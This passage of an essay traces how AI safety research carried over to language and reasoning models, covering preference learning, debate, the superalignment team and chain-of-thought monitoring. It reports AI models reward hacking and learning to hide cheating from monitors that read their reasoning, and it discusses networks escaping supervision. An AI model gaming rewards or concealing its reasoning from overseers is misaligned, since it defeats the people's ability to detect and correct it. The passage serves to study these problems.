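Other ideas carried over well. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that agents could learn to play Atari games and control simulated robots from human preferences. OpenAI was using the method on language models by 2019, and it became central to ChatGPT in 2022. Part of the agenda therefore moved to language models within about two years, before most people had heard of them.

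Debate took longer to test. Irving and colleagues tried it on images in 2018. Kenton and colleagues report that the first experiments with written passages, in 2022, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, and that later results were mixed. Their own evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking came eight years after debate was proposed. The idea survived the change of technology, but a method that takes eight years to test would be of little use against a failure that occurs within two years.

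### From language models to reasoning models

The next change, to reasoning models, went faster. OpenAI released its first in September 2024. By March 2025, its researchers had reported that reading a model's written reasoning could reveal cheating, and that penalizing the model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide that reasoning. The accident at Google reproduced their result. According to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reading this reasoning is now among Google's most effective techniques. Google avoids training models directly against the monitors that read it.

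Reasoning models also made some older problems urgent again. Developers train them by trial and error on tasks that a computer can grade, so reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues had discussed in 2016, returned on a much larger scale. Researchers who had kept working on it through the years of language models were well prepared. Even people who are sure that deep learning will last therefore have reason to support some variety in research, because they may be wrong about which of its problems will matter.

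Safety researchers can change subject within months when the new systems are neural networks. In the two changes since 2016, they kept their programming tools and experimental skills, and many kept the same employer. Companies had already chosen the new technology because it was more capable, so the researchers had to follow. In a shift away from deep learning, researchers would lose many of those tools and skills, and they might have to begin while the old methods still seemed to work. Neither earlier change tested whether they would shift under those conditions.

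### Acting on a prediction

OpenAI once acted on the argument that human supervision would fail, before the predicted failure had happened. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, saying that existing methods relied on people's ability to supervise AI. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left.

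The research continued elsewhere. Jan Leike, one of those leaders, moved to Anthropic and is among the researchers who set Claude agents to work on learning from weaker supervisors. But it remains a small part of the field, making up about 3% of the outputs Arb Research counted for 2025. All of this work tries to improve the supervision of trained networks, as one would expect from people who had been warned that present methods might fail but had no replacement for them.

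Google's refusal to train against its monitors is a more modest example of acting early. The technique would have made its models' reasoning look better immediately, but Google expected it to hide their misbehaviour later. Experiments on existing models supported the decision, and Google did not have to stop building anything. A theorist who predicted that some future network would escape all supervision could offer no such experiment and would be asking for a much larger sacrifice.
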